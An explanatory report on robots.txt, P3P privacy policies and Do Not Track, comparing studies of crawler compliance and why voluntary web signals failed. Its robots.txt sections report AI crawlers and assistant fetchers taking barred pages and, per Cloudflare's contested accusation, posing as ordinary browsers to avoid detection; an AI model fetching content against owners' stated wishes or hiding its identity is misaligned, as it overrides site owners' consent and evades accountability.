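The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact figures. A bot that makes only a few requests an hour meets a crawl delay without reading it, which may inflate the first score. Crawl delay is also not part of RFC 9309, and Google ignores it, so some bots that broke this rule still followed the standard.

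The score for a full ban has a different problem, which is that it mixes obedience with how often a bot checks the rules. It depends on the share of a bot's requests that go to robots.txt, the one file a banned bot may still fetch. A bot that reads the file once and leaves scores 1, and a bot that reads it once and then takes four pages scores 0.2. But a bot that reads the file 40 times and takes ten pages scores 0.8, even though it took more than twice as many pages as the second bot.

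The researchers also introduced the versions in a fixed order, so any change in the mix of bots during the experiment would look like an effect of stricter rules. The standard also lets crawlers use a saved copy of the file for up to 24 hours, so some visits just after each change broke no rule the crawler could have known about.

The scores are also uncertain because a scraper that borrows a well-known crawler's name lowers that crawler's score, and because a single institution's websites may attract a different mix of bots than a newspaper's or a shop's.

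### Liu and colleagues: most large companies' crawlers obey

Liu and colleagues set up two small websites. One site's robots.txt file used an asterisk to bar all crawlers, and the other's barred AI crawlers by name. The researchers linked to both sites from pages they controlled and recorded visits from September 2024 to March 2025. They checked visitors' IP addresses as well as their names, which reduced the risk of mistaking an impostor for the real crawler.

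Of the nine AI crawlers that visited, seven obeyed robots.txt: one each from Amazon, Apple, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, and two from OpenAI. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file but took pages anyway. ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's user-triggered fetcher, visited once without reading the file.

In November 2024 the researchers asked AI assistants to open the sites. The assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products obeyed robots.txt. Outside companies run their own fetching programs for apps in ChatGPT's store. Of 23 such programs, only one read and obeyed the file, and 20 never requested it.

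These tests identify crawlers better than Kim and colleagues' records do, but the tests cover only a few. Most of the 24 AI crawler names on the researchers' list either never appeared in the tests or didn't belong to a crawler. The test sites also held only basic text and images. A crawler's maker lost almost nothing by obeying robots.txt on these sites, and may decide differently for a site with millions of valuable pages.

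### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Kim and colleagues' average of 0.261 for a full ban is much lower than Liu and colleagues' result, in which seven of nine crawlers obeyed. Much of the difference comes from which bots each study counted. Kim and colleagues averaged over 130 bots of many kinds, while Liu and colleagues' nine crawlers came mainly from large companies with reputations to protect. Adding the 23 programs from ChatGPT's app store to those nine lowers the share that obeyed from 78% to 25% (eight of 32).

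The two studies also define obedience differently. Liu and colleagues recorded only whether a crawler stayed away from the pages. Kim and colleagues gave each bot a graded score, so a few stray requests would lower the score of an otherwise careful crawler. Liu and colleagues also left their rules unchanged, so a crawler could not break them by relying on an outdated copy of the file.

These results fit the condition from the previous section. Large companies that publish their crawlers' names have customers, licensing partners and regulators to think about, and site owners can recognise their visits, while the operator of an obscure scraper has little to lose. Size alone does not ensure compliance, though, as ByteDance's Bytespider shows.

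A site's text can also end up in a model even if crawlers obey the site's robots.txt. Cui and colleagues gave language models sentences from sites that barred the relevant AI crawlers and asked for the next sentence. The models produced hundreds of close matches. This is weak evidence that crawlers disobeyed, because the prompts to the commercial models included words from the correct answer. Most of the models were also tested on text dated before May 2023, three months before GPTBot's name was public and sites could bar it. The companies could have copied the text before any rule existed, or obtained it from Common Crawl or a licensed source. A robots.txt rule applies only to future crawling and doesn't remove copies that already exist.

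### Crawlers that do not give their names

Both studies depend on crawlers identifying themselves. In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of hiding the identity of some of its crawlers. Cloudflare said that when sites blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, other programs fetched the pages while posing as an ordinary browser. Perplexity rejected the accusation, saying that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's, and that an assistant fetching a page to answer a person's question is different from a crawler gathering pages in bulk.

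Neither company is neutral, since Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots and Perplexity needs access to pages. Their dispute still shows a weakness in robots.txt that better rules cannot fix. A site owner can write a rule for a crawler only by name, and can blame a company for breaking the rule only if the visit can be traced to that company. A crawler that poses as a browser therefore lowers p, the chance of detection.

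A crawler name missing from a company's published list is not necessarily a disguise. When Cui and colleagues used the research feature of Google's Gemini assistant, a bot visited their server under the name "Google", which is not in Google's list of crawlers. A site owner who wrote robots.txt rules from that list would have had no rule for it.

### What later traffic figures add

TollBit, which sells a paywall for bots, regularly publishes figures from the sites it monitors. It reported that 3.3% of AI bots' requests violated robots.txt in the last quarter of 2024 and 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025 (TollBit, 2025). By the last quarter of 2025, the figure had reached 30%, according to Digiday.

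Part of the increase may come from site owners closing more pages to bots, rather than from bots complying less. The percentages are shares of all requests, including requests for pages that nobody has closed. Suppose a bot never reads robots.txt and picks pages at random. If owners close 10% of the pages, 10% of its requests break a rule. If they later close 30%, the figure triples, even though the bot behaves exactly as before. Owners did add many restrictions in this period. A better measure would divide the forbidden requests by the number of times a bot had a rule to obey.

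TollBit's figures for the first half of 2026 cover page fetchers, the programs that open a page when somebody asks an AI assistant a question. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (2026), about 15% of the fetchers TollBit identified on European sites reached pages that the owners had closed. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that named them in robots.txt. TollBit counts every such visit as a violation, even where the operator has said that robots.txt may not apply to pages a person requested. PPC Land adds that a fetcher may have a low count only because it is obscure, since a bot that no owner has named has no specific rule to break.

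Training crawlers still produce 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, according to the security company HUMAN (Fortune, 2026), but their share is shrinking. Liu and colleagues found that this category complied best with robots.txt, so the most compliant crawlers are becoming a smaller part of the AI traffic that site owners see.

### Owners who cannot use the file

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, and 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, 75% of that group said they would probably use it, although 77% did not trust AI companies to respect it. One asked why "a polite notice on a website" would stop companies that copyright had not stopped.

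Many of the artists had no way to publish the notice. Among 38 who had their own websites and already knew of robots.txt, 27 had not used it, most often because they did not know how, and nine said they had no control over its contents. Of the 1,182 artists' websites also examined, more than three-quarters used one of eight hosting services. Only the paid version of one service, Wix, let customers edit the file directly, and none of the artists on it had done so.

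Squarespace offered a single button that adds a ban on ten AI crawlers, yet only 49 of its 293 artists (17%) had pressed it. At Carbonmade, which bars two AI crawlers by default, every artist's site carried the ban. Low adoption is therefore poor evidence that artists are content to have their work used for training. Squarespace also described the button misleadingly, promising that AI companies would not scan the site to train their models when the button only added a request to robots.txt.

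### Blocking by intermediaries

An owner can also have a server refuse to send pages to a crawler. Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites first as an ordinary browser and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, and 14% of the sites turned the crawlers away. Only 2% of those sites also named the crawlers in robots.txt, so most of these owners blocked them without first asking them to stay away.

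Many site owners leave the blocking of crawlers to an intermediary such as Cloudflare, whose servers receive each request before it reaches the website. Liu and colleagues bought Cloudflare's service for their own site and sent requests under about 600 crawler names, first with the option to block AI bots off and then with it on. The option blocked 17 AI crawlers. Cloudflare did not publish the list of crawlers it blocked, so customers could not tell which ones it missed. Of 1,875 popular sites on Cloudflare whose setting the researchers could determine, 107 (5.7%) had the option on in October 2024.

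Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* calls this kind of enforcement far more effective than voluntary standards like robots.txt. Liu and colleagues' tests support the claim for crawlers that identify themselves and do a single job. The claim fails for companies like Google and Apple, which use the same crawler to collect pages for search and for training. Blocking Google's crawler also removes a site from much of Google's search. An owner who wants search visitors but no AI training therefore has to let the crawler in and use the name Google-Extended in robots.txt to ask Google to leave the pages out of its models.

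## Why did so many P3P privacy statements turn out false?

Robots.txt fails when crawlers ignore it, but browsers did act on P3P, the format in which websites described their privacy practices. From 2001, Microsoft's Internet Explorer, then the dominant browser, blocked some cookies that arrived without a P3P statement. Websites therefore had a reason to send a statement but hardly any reason to make it accurate.

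### Full policies and compact policies

A full P3P policy is a file in XML, a format that labels each piece of information so that programs can find it. Its multiple-choice answers cover 17 categories of data, 12 purposes and six kinds of recipient. Cranor, Egelman and colleagues (2007), in *P3P Deployment on Websites*, explain that a browser must first fetch a separate file, usually from /w3c/p3p.xml, to locate the policy and determine which parts of the site it covers.

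Fetching two files before accepting a cookie takes time, so P3P also has a compact policy, a row of short codes called tokens. The server sends it in a header along with the cookie:

```
P3P: CP="NOI CUR OUR NOR COM"
```

| Token | Subject | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| NOI | Access | The site keeps no information that identifies the visitor |
| CUR | Purpose | The site uses the data to provide the service the visitor asked for |
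| OUR | Recipients | Only the site and companies that help it meet the request get the data |
| NOR | Retention | The site keeps nothing after the visit |
| COM | Category | The data describe the visitor's computer |

The compact policy is only a summary. The P3P specification requires any site that sends one to also publish a full policy and to make its compact statements "in good faith".

### The price of a third-party cookie

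A third-party cookie belongs to a site other than the one in the browser's address bar, such as an advertising company whose banner appears on a newspaper's page. Companies can use these cookies to follow a person from site to site. Microsoft (2001) announced that Internet Explorer 6 would filter cookies by their compact policies, and called a cookie "unsatisfactory" if the policy admitted using personal data for secondary purposes without giving the visitor a choice. Microsoft staff explained the default rules in a *TechNet Chat* (2001):

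| Compact policy | Cookie from the site in the address bar | Third-party cookie |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accept, but never send it back when the site appears inside another site's page | Block |
| Satisfactory | Accept | Accept |
| Unsatisfactory | Delete at the end of the session | Block |

The browser did not consult full policies when it made these decisions.

Many companies noticed P3P only when the new browser began to block their cookies. eWeek's *IE* (2001) describes sites rushing to write policies that October, although the browser had only 8% of the market. Ari Schwartz of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who had helped develop P3P, said companies seemed not to have paid attention until then. DoubleClick, which served up to 60 billion advertisements a month, had a policy ready when the browser came out. Other companies found that the browser treated them as third parties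 on their own websites because they hosted some features at a second address. In internal documents seen by BetaNews, AOL warned that the browser was blocking AOL's own content and banners because they lacked a P3P header.

### How many sites took part

When W3C approved P3P in April 2002, six of the ten most popular websites and 30% of the top hundred already used it, according to InternetNews' *Finally, Agreement on P3P*. Growth was uneven after that. In February 2006, Cranor and colleagues rechecked lists of sites that an earlier study had checked in 2003. They found full P3P policies on 25% of 84 popular sites and 11% of 282 randomly chosen ones, down from 31% and 12%. Across all ten lists, adoption rose from 10% to 14%, mainly because of news and US government sites. Adoption on government sites rose from 2% to 32% after a 2002 law required federal agencies to publish machine-readable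 privacy policies.

Some of these sites' owners had never chosen to use P3P. Yahoo automatically attached its own P3P policy to the websites it hosted for customers, even though the customers' practices might be quite different from those in the policy. That policy accounted for 28% of the P3P results in the researchers' test searches.

The full policies were often unreliable too. Cranor and colleagues compared the full P3P policies of 21 popular sites with their written privacy policies and found 217 conflicts, with at least one at every site. Eleven sites said in writing that they shared data with third parties but left this out of their P3P policies. Wachovia, a bank that let people open accounts online, declared in P3P that it collected neither contact details nor government identity numbers. Its customer service department insisted that the bank had no P3P policy.

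Some of the conflicts didn't make a site look better than it was. Yahoo's P3P policy listed more data collection than its written one, perhaps to cover all the sites Yahoo hosted. Twelve sites stated how long they kept data only in P3P, which required an answer. The researchers couldn't tell which of two conflicting policies was true. But at a medium privacy setting, seven of the 21 sites avoided a warning that their written policies would have triggered.

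### Errors in a third of compact policies

In *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues checked compact policies on a much larger scale. They visited 55,636 web addresses in August 2010 and found 33,139 sites that sent a compact policy. Most of the addresses came from the records of Privacy Finder, a search engine that members of the team had built to display P3P information, so the sample doesn't represent the whole web. They added the 100 most visited sites, every site with a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe, and 75 advertising networks.

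The team couldn't read thousands of written policies, so it wrote software to find P3P statements that had to be wrong based on their contents alone. The software looked for tokens that P3P doesn't define, missing answers to required questions, and answers that contradict each other.

| Error | Sites | Share of 33,139 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the errors below, or a rarer contradiction | 11,176 | 33.7% |
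| Required tokens missing | 6,402 | 19.3% |
| Claims to analyse individuals, but lists no data that could identify them | 3,977 | 12.0% |
| Claims to contact visitors for marketing, but lists no contact details | 3,899 | 11.8% |
| Tokens that don't exist | 3,839 | 11.6% |

Some sites made several of these errors. A few companies that host many sites accounted for many of the faulty policies, including 2,575 from the hosting service tripod.com. Counting each distinct policy on a domain only once lowers the error rate from 34% to 24%. But the software could not detect false statements in well-formed policies, so the true share of inaccurate policies was probably higher.

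Popular sites did no better than the rest. Of the 100 most visited, 48 sent a compact policy and 21 of those had errors. Only 7,016 of the 33,139 sites (21%) had the full policy that P3P requires.

### Mistakes and evasion

Many of the errors look like honest mistakes. People swapped letters, writing OPT for OTP or TIA for TAI. Others used CUS, apparently remembering a "customize" option from an early draft of the standard. Another 5,295 sites added an unnecessary letter to the token CUR, which didn't change its meaning. Leon and colleagues left these sites out of the error count.

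Innocent explanations are harder to find for Amazon, whose entire policy was the invented token AMZN, and for the film database IMDb, which sent IMDB. Facebook's policy in 2009 was the word HONK. By 2010 Facebook had switched to two real tokens, which meant only that there were ways to resolve privacy disputes and that a law might apply to them. But its written policy described using cookies for advertising and logins.

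Most cases fall between these extremes. The researchers treated a full policy as a clue to the site owner's intent, since someone trying to follow the standard is more likely to publish one. About 27% of sites with error-free compact policies also had a full policy, compared with about 7% of those with missing or invented tokens. Among sites that contradicted themselves on subtler points, such as whether they made decisions about identified individuals, the share was as high as 40%. Leon and colleagues concluded that the owners of these sites had often acted in good faith but misunderstood the vocabulary. They attributed most errors, however, to people who wrote a policy to get past Internet Explorer's filter without considering whether it was accurate.

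Thousands of website operators had copied their policy from somewhere else. The researchers found the incomplete policy "CAO PSA OUR" on 2,756 sites, a quarter of all those with errors, and traced it to Microsoft's support website. Microsoft had recommended it as a fix for a bug in Internet Explorer, which sometimes treated a site's own content as a third party's when it appeared in a frame. A programmer who pasted in this line may only have wanted a login page to work again, and may never have learned that it made claims about privacy.

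A blog post on the O'Reilly website offered a different compact policy, promising that it "enables your cookie to survive any privacy setting". Leon and colleagues found it on 4,360 sites. It was well formed, so none of those sites counted towards the 11,176. The team checked 30 of them by hand. They could find no written privacy policy on 15, and none of the other 15 had one that properly matched the compact policy. The sample was small, and half of it came from the domains that used this compact policy most. But if the other copies were no better, the actual number of false statements was thousands higher than the software's count.

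### Why nonsense passed the filter

Internet Explorer searched each compact policy for combinations of tokens that the user's settings ruled out. It skipped tokens it did not recognise and never checked that the required ones were present. In P3P, leaving out a token means denying the practice it describes, so a site that lists no categories of data is declaring that it collects none. Internet Explorer therefore treated a meaningless policy as if it promised perfect privacy.

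Take an advertising company that uses identifiable personal data for secondary purposes and gives people no choice. Under the default settings, its third-party cookies would fare as follows:

| What the company sends | The browser's response |
|---|---|
| No policy | Block |
| An accurate policy | Block |
| A well-formed but false policy | Accept |
| HONK | Accept |

An accurate policy would have helped this company no more than having no policy at all. To get its cookies accepted honestly, it would have had to change its practices or offer people a choice, while a false policy took only one line of text. The risk was also small, because the browser could not detect what happened to the data afterwards. Regulators from several jurisdictions had said in 2002 that P3P statements were as binding as written ones. But by 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business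 practices, had never done so over a machine-readable policy. The company could therefore expect to gain more than it lost by lying, since the gain was certain and the expected penalty was close to zero.

Programs that read web formats often skip words they don't know, so that designers can add new words later without breaking old software. This is harmless when an unknown word only adds detail. Internet Explorer, however, accepted cookies because certain words were absent, so skipping the unknown ones gave sites a way through. (An AI agent's software faces a similar choice when it reads tool annotations, in which software tools describe their own effects.)

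Leon and colleagues calculated that the default filter would have let through 98% of the faulty policies and 99% of all the policies they collected. In practice, the browser was checking whether a policy existed and almost never rejecting one for its content. The 99% figure does not prove that nearly everyone lied, because sites whose honest policies would have failed the filter gained nothing by sending them and would tend to drop out of the sample or change their practices.

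### Microsoft against Google

The loophole became the subject of a public dispute in February 2012. After a researcher reported that Google had bypassed cookie settings in Apple's Safari browser, Microsoft checked whether Google was doing the same in Internet Explorer, according to Out-Law. It found that Google was sending a header that read "This is not a P3P policy!", followed by a link to an explanation, as quoted by IT Pro. A person reading the header would learn that Google was making no promise, but the browser found no valid tokens in it and treated it as a statement that Google would not use the cookie for any purpose. Dean Hachamovitch, who ran Internet Explorer at Microsoft, accused Google of bypassing users' privacy settings and asked it to commit to honouring them.

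In a reply that GeekWire printed in full, Google senior vice president Rachel Whetstone called it impractical to comply with a format from 2002 while offering modern services such as Facebook's "Like" buttons or Google account sign-in on other companies' websites. She added that Google had been open about its approach and that thousands of other sites did not send valid policies either, and she pointed out that Microsoft itself had recommended an invalid policy.

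The argument about modern services is only partly convincing, because Google's difficulty seems to have come more from Internet Explorer's rules than from P3P's vocabulary. P3P had a category for login identifiers and a token for "other uses" that a site could explain in its written policy, so Google could probably have described much of what its cookies did. But a truthful description might have led Internet Explorer to block the cookies, which would have broken the buttons and logins. The browser's few rules could not distinguish a third party that a person wanted to use from one that was tracking that person.

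Whetstone was right that the problem was old and widespread, though the 11,176 sites she cited included many with simple typing errors. About a quarter of the 11,176 used the line Microsoft had recommended. Leon and colleagues had also found errors in the policies of four Microsoft sites, including microsoft.com. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian complained that Microsoft had done nothing when Facebook and Amazon exploited the loophole, and objected only after Google did the same.

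Microsoft eventually offered a stricter check, an option in Internet Explorer 10 and 11 that rejects any compact policy with undefined tokens (Microsoft, *Strict P3P Validation*, 2013). Users had to turn it on in the advanced settings, and Leon and colleagues had noted that the vast majority of users never change their privacy settings. The option would also have accepted the O'Reilly line, since every token in it was defined. Leon and colleagues had expected stricter checking to reduce the errors they could detect, but thought that harder-to-detect errors might then increase.

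By that time no other mainstream browser supported P3P. Netscape once had, but its successors let users block third-party cookies regardless of their purpose. W3C now lists all the P3P specifications as retired.

### Could a seal have made the statements reliable?

An outside certifier might be able to verify statements that a browser cannot. TRUSTe sold privacy seals for websites to display, and 391 sites with its seal also sent a compact policy. Leon and colleagues found errors in 134 of these policies (34.3%), almost exactly the rate in the whole sample, and inferred that TRUSTe did not review compact policies when it issued seals.

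Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, had already asked whether sites with a seal deserved more trust in general. Adverse selection occurs when an offer attracts the people it suits least, as when bad drivers buy the most insurance. An easily obtained seal may appeal most to sites that have something to hide. To inform visitors, it has to go to trustworthy sites more often than to untrustworthy ones:

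P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

Edelman tested this on about half a million of the most popular websites, using data from the company SiteAdvisor. Its software entered a fresh email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

| Seal | Untrustworthy sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites without it |
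|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 50 of 924 (5.4%) | 13,148 of 528,457 (2.5%) |
| BBBOnLine | 3 of 287 (1.0%) | 13,196 of 529,094 (2.5%) |

TRUSTe seals appeared on 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who saw the seal should have trusted the site less. The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type. It also held among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

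TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. The objection has some merit. TRUSTe's rules for the seal did not limit how many emails a site sent or what software it offered, so a site could keep every promise to TRUSTe and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman replied in effect that visitors take a seal as a sign of good conduct generally, without studying the rules behind it.

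He also gave reasons to doubt TRUSTe's enforcement of its own rules. The company earned a fee for each site it certified and nothing for turning one away. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. Its members seem to have become worse over time as well. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 sites in January 2006. (This comparison assumes that sites had not changed their behaviour in the meantime.)

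BBBOnLine, a seal from the Better Business Bureau, looks better in the table. It examined applicants more closely and required them to first join a local branch of the bureau. But with only three untrustworthy members, its advantage was not statistically significant, and among sites with forms or downloads it had an estimated disadvantage. Its stricter process was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals when Edelman collected his figures, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

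## Why did Do Not Track get widespread browser support but little effect?

Do Not Track reversed the roles that websites and browsers had in P3P. The browser sent a request, and the companies behind websites and advertising decided whether to honour it. By the end of 2012 every major browser could send the request, but most of those companies ignored it. Browser makers needed only a few lines of code to add the signal, while advertising companies that honoured it would lose data they made money from.

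### From a list to a single bit

In 2007, ten American consumer groups called for a national Do Not Track list, modelled on the Do Not Call list for telemarketing. It would have named the domains that advertisers used to track people, so that browsers could refuse to contact them. Nobody built it. Hoyt (2020), in *The sad, slow-motion death of Do Not Track*, recounts how Christopher Soghoian, the privacy researcher who later criticised Microsoft over P3P, tried another approach in July 2009. He and Sid Stamm wrote an add-on for the Firefox browser that sent two headers with every HTTP request:

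```
X-Behavioral-Ad-Opt-Out: 1
X-Do-Not-Track: 1
```

Soghoian wanted two headers because many advertising companies let people opt out of targeted advertisements but kept collecting data about those who did. Later versions had only one header, and the main dispute over its meaning was whether it applied to data collection or only to targeting.

In the final format, "DNT: 1" means the user prefers not to be tracked, and "DNT: 0" means the user allows it. A browser whose user has expressed no preference sends neither. The header doesn't specify which data, or which uses of it, the user objects to.

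Browser makers adopted Do Not Track after the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) backed it. The FTC's chairman, Jon Leibowitz, departed from his prepared remarks at a Senate hearing on 27 July 2010 to call for an industry-led Do Not Track programme. FTC staff endorsed the idea in a report that December. The endorsement prompted browser makers to take it seriously, according to *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* (Tene and Hughes, 2014). Mozilla added the header to Firefox in January 2011, Microsoft to Internet Explorer in March and Apple to Safari in April. Google added it to Chrome in November 2012.

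### Two years of negotiation

W3C's Tracking Protection Working Group first met in September 2011. It had to write one document specifying the header and another describing what companies should do when they received it. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog took part, and reported in *Is a Do Not Track Agreement Possible?* that participants had nearly agreed on the header but remained far apart on companies' obligations.

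They had disagreed about how to define tracking even before the group existed. At a workshop in April 2011, participants hummed to show which definition they preferred as a starting point. They split fairly evenly between all tracking, tracking for targeted advertising only, and a broad definition with exceptions.

At a White House event in February 2012, the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), which runs the advertising industry's self-regulation programme, said it expected to add browser signals to the programme within nine months. But opting out under the programme stopped targeted advertisements without stopping the tracking behind them.

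Three months later Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the header by default. The working group agreed in June that browsers should not do this, but in August Microsoft confirmed that it would go ahead.

Tene and Hughes, who interviewed people involved in the talks, also blame the way W3C ran them. Nobody knew exactly what counted as consensus, and anyone could reopen an old issue. Large companies paid more than $68,000 to take part, and advertising groups attended alongside their own member companies. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher who took part as a privacy advocate, thought the advertising groups had packed the meetings to prevent agreements they disliked. By March 2014 the group had held 105 teleconferences, typically ninety minutes long.

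### What counted as tracking

In the summer of 2013 the group had to choose between the co-chairs' text, called the June Draft, and one from the DAA. W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013), by the co-chairs Matthias Schunter and Peter Swire, compares the two. The June Draft defined tracking as keeping or using data after an exchange with the browser was over, if the data could be associated with a particular user or device. The DAA's definition covered only the domains and page addresses a person had visited across unrelated sites.

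Under the DAA's proposal, a company could turn a person's browsing history into scores for different interests, delete the addresses and keep the scores. Shane Wiley of Yahoo gave the example of a cookie numbered 1234, with a score of 4 for off-road vehicles and 14 for buying flowers. If that person's browser sent "DNT: 1", the two texts would have had these consequences for an advertising company:

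| What the company wants to do | June Draft | DAA proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the addresses of pages visited, linked to cookie 1234 | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Keep interest scores linked to cookie 1234 | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Choose advertisements using those scores | Not allowed | Allowed |

Both texts made exceptions for certain uses. The advertising groups wanted to keep detailed browsing records, sometimes for years, for purposes such as security and accounting.

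Anyone who wanted to avoid targeted ads would still have needed the industry's existing opt-out, which relied on a cookie and disappeared when the user cleared cookies. According to the law firm Perkins Coie (2013), the DAA argued that its proposal was the most likely to be accepted by the companies that would have to act on it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, questioned why wide adoption should matter so much. In a comment that Doty forwarded to the working group's mailing list, EFF said its top priority was that people who sent the header not be tracked.

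Justin Brookman of the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out that a company could delete a page's address but keep a precise description of its content, which is the sensitive part. The co-chairs rejected the DAA's proposal on 15 July 2013, finding it less protective of privacy than the industry's own earlier initiatives.

Mayer resigned that month, seeing no path to consensus. The DAA left in September. It complained in a letter, printed in AdExchanger's *Ad Industry Consortium Quits ‘Do Not Track’ Group*, that the group had still not defined "tracking" or the harm it wanted to prevent, and accused Swire of abandoning W3C's procedures. Some of the DAA's member associations stayed on. One of them, the Network Advertising Initiative, explained its later departure in *It Is Time to Move On from the W3C “Do Not Track” Process*, saying that a group of nearly 70 companies, associations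 and experts had shrunk to barely a dozen individuals.

Those who remained did agree on a definition. In the final specification, tracking includes keeping or using data "derived from" a person's activity across different parties' sites, which would cover interest scores. But too few companies had implemented the specification for W3C to make it a standard, and the group closed on 17 January 2019.

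### What websites did with the header

Gizmodo reported in 2018 that only a handful of sites, not including its own, respected the header. The table below combines Gizmodo's findings with those of Hoyt and Perkins Coie.

| Company | Response to "DNT: 1" |
|---|---|
| Pinterest | Stopped using data from other sites to target advertisements; still acted on the header in 2020 |
| Medium | Stopped sending the visitor's data to third parties; still acted on the header in 2020 |
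| Twitter | Treated it as a request not to collect data; stopped in May 2017 |
| Yahoo | Honoured it at first; stopped in 2014 |
| Reddit | Honoured it at first, according to Hoyt; later ignored it |
| Google, Facebook | Never honoured it |

These entries rest mainly on the companies' own statements, not on tests of how their sites behaved. This hardly matters for companies that openly ignored the header, but claims to have honoured it are harder to verify.

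Yahoo described itself as the first major technology company to implement Do Not Track. When it withdrew its support, it said it had yet to see a single standard that was effective, easy to use and widely adopted. Peter Eckersley of EFF called the decision "frankly, scandalous" in eWeek's *Yahoo Backs Away From ‘Do Not Track’ Despite Its Promise* (2014).

In a Forrester survey that Gizmodo cites, a quarter of American adults said they used Do Not Track, but only 9% of visitors to Gizmodo's group of sites sent the header. The survey may overstate use because people can confuse the setting with other privacy tools, and one company's visitors may not be typical.

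### Did Microsoft's default kill the agreement?

Tene and Hughes report that everyone they interviewed, on both sides, called Microsoft's decision cataclysmic. The advertising industry had been willing to discuss an opt-out because it expected few people to change the default. By April 2013, fewer than 2 million people, under 0.7% of the US population, had used the DAA's own opt-out. By July, Mike Zaneis of the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade association, said 20% to 25% of its members' users were sending the Do Not Track header, and he expected the share to approach 50% soon.

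The second percentage is about thirty times the first, although the two have different bases. The cost of honouring the header had grown accordingly, which made ignoring it more tempting.

The industry also objected on principle. The DAA said companies would not honour signals that consumers had not set themselves, because such signals did not reflect a consumer's choice. Wiley added that antivirus programs, browser add-ons and Wi-Fi routers could insert the header, and no website could tell which signals a person had chosen to send. Roy Fielding, an editor of the header's specification, changed the Apache web server software to discard the header when it came from Internet Explorer 10.

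The rule that the setting stays off until a user chooses otherwise supported the industry on this point, though Fielding and Singer accept that using a product sold for its privacy can count as a choice. Privacy advocates in the working group had also accepted that the header should be off by default, but they objected to the industry's remedy, which would also have affected everyone who had turned the header on deliberately. Aleecia McDonald, a former co-chair, said the DAA's proposal would let companies claim to comply while still tracking and targeting people who sent the header.

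The argument about choice also applies to people who leave the setting off. Someone who has never opened a browser's privacy settings has not chosen to be tracked. Critics of the DAA's programme noted that far fewer people used its opt-out than told pollsters they were concerned about tracking. Supporters replied that many people who visited the DAA's site and learned about targeted advertising chose not to opt out.

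Microsoft's decision clearly changed the industry's position. Zaneis told the group that the industry had been prepared to treat the header as an opt-out from targeted advertising, but that this was "no longer tenable". Without the default, Do Not Track might have survived in that weaker form.

Microsoft's default is less likely to have prevented a stronger agreement. Participants had disagreed about what tracking meant since April 2011, more than a year before Microsoft's announcement. Support for the header did not recover after Microsoft dropped the default in April 2015, and Twitter abandoned the header two years later. The 2018 survey also suggests that demand might eventually have grown without Microsoft, since it found a level of use close to the one that had alarmed the IAB in 2013. Tene and Hughes's evidence is also thinner than the word "everyone" implies, because they cite six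 interviewees, two of them officials whose agencies had run separate negotiations.

### Was the missing definition the cause?

Companies that stopped honouring the header usually blamed the lack of a common standard. Reddit's privacy policy says there is "no accepted standard" for responding to it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had worked on Do Not Track with Mayer, saw the same difficulty and asked, "But opt out of what?" (quoted in Stanford CIS's *'Do not track'?*).

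The lack of an agreed definition hurt Do Not Track. Two sites could both say they honoured it and mean different things, so users could not know what the setting did. But Pinterest, Medium and Twitter all found useful ways to respond to the signal without waiting for W3C. From August 2015, companies also had a W3C draft on compliance and a stricter EFF policy to choose from, and few adopted either. An industry standard needs the industry's agreement, which advertising companies were withholding. The missing definition was therefore as much a result of the conflict as a cause of the failure.

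Advertising companies also disagreed among themselves. The proposed rules were strictest for third parties. AppNexus, an advertising technology company, complained that this would favour Google and Facebook, which people also visit directly. Some industry participants told Tene and Hughes that they worried less about privacy advocates than about rivals using the standard to gain an advantage.

### Nothing to lose by failing to agree

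Narayanan gave a different explanation to Gizmodo in 2018. He said Do Not Track could have succeeded only if failing to reach a deal had been worse for the advertising industry than reaching one. The threat of federal legislation brought advertisers into negotiations around 2011, but that threat gradually disappeared. The long negotiations then helped the industry by creating "the illusion of a voluntary self-regulatory process" that made a law seem unnecessary.

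The early events fit this account well. In December 2010, the IAB said that a government-imposed Do Not Track system would amount to a state-sponsored ad-blocking programme. Soon afterwards, Princeton CITP's *Some Technical Clarifications About Do Not Track* put the odds of a bill in the new Congress at "quite good". Just over a year later, at an event held by the White House and the FTC, the industry promised to recognise browser signals.

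The timing of the DAA's exit fits this explanation less well. In the summer of 2013, Senator Jay Rockefeller had recently reintroduced a Do Not Track bill, and the FTC's new chairwoman, Edith Ramirez, was calling a working system "long overdue". AdExchanger reported a general view that failure at W3C would make blunt legislation more likely. So the threat had not visibly disappeared when the DAA left. The DAA may have judged that Congress would not act, and if so it was right. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2019 made no progress in its first year either.

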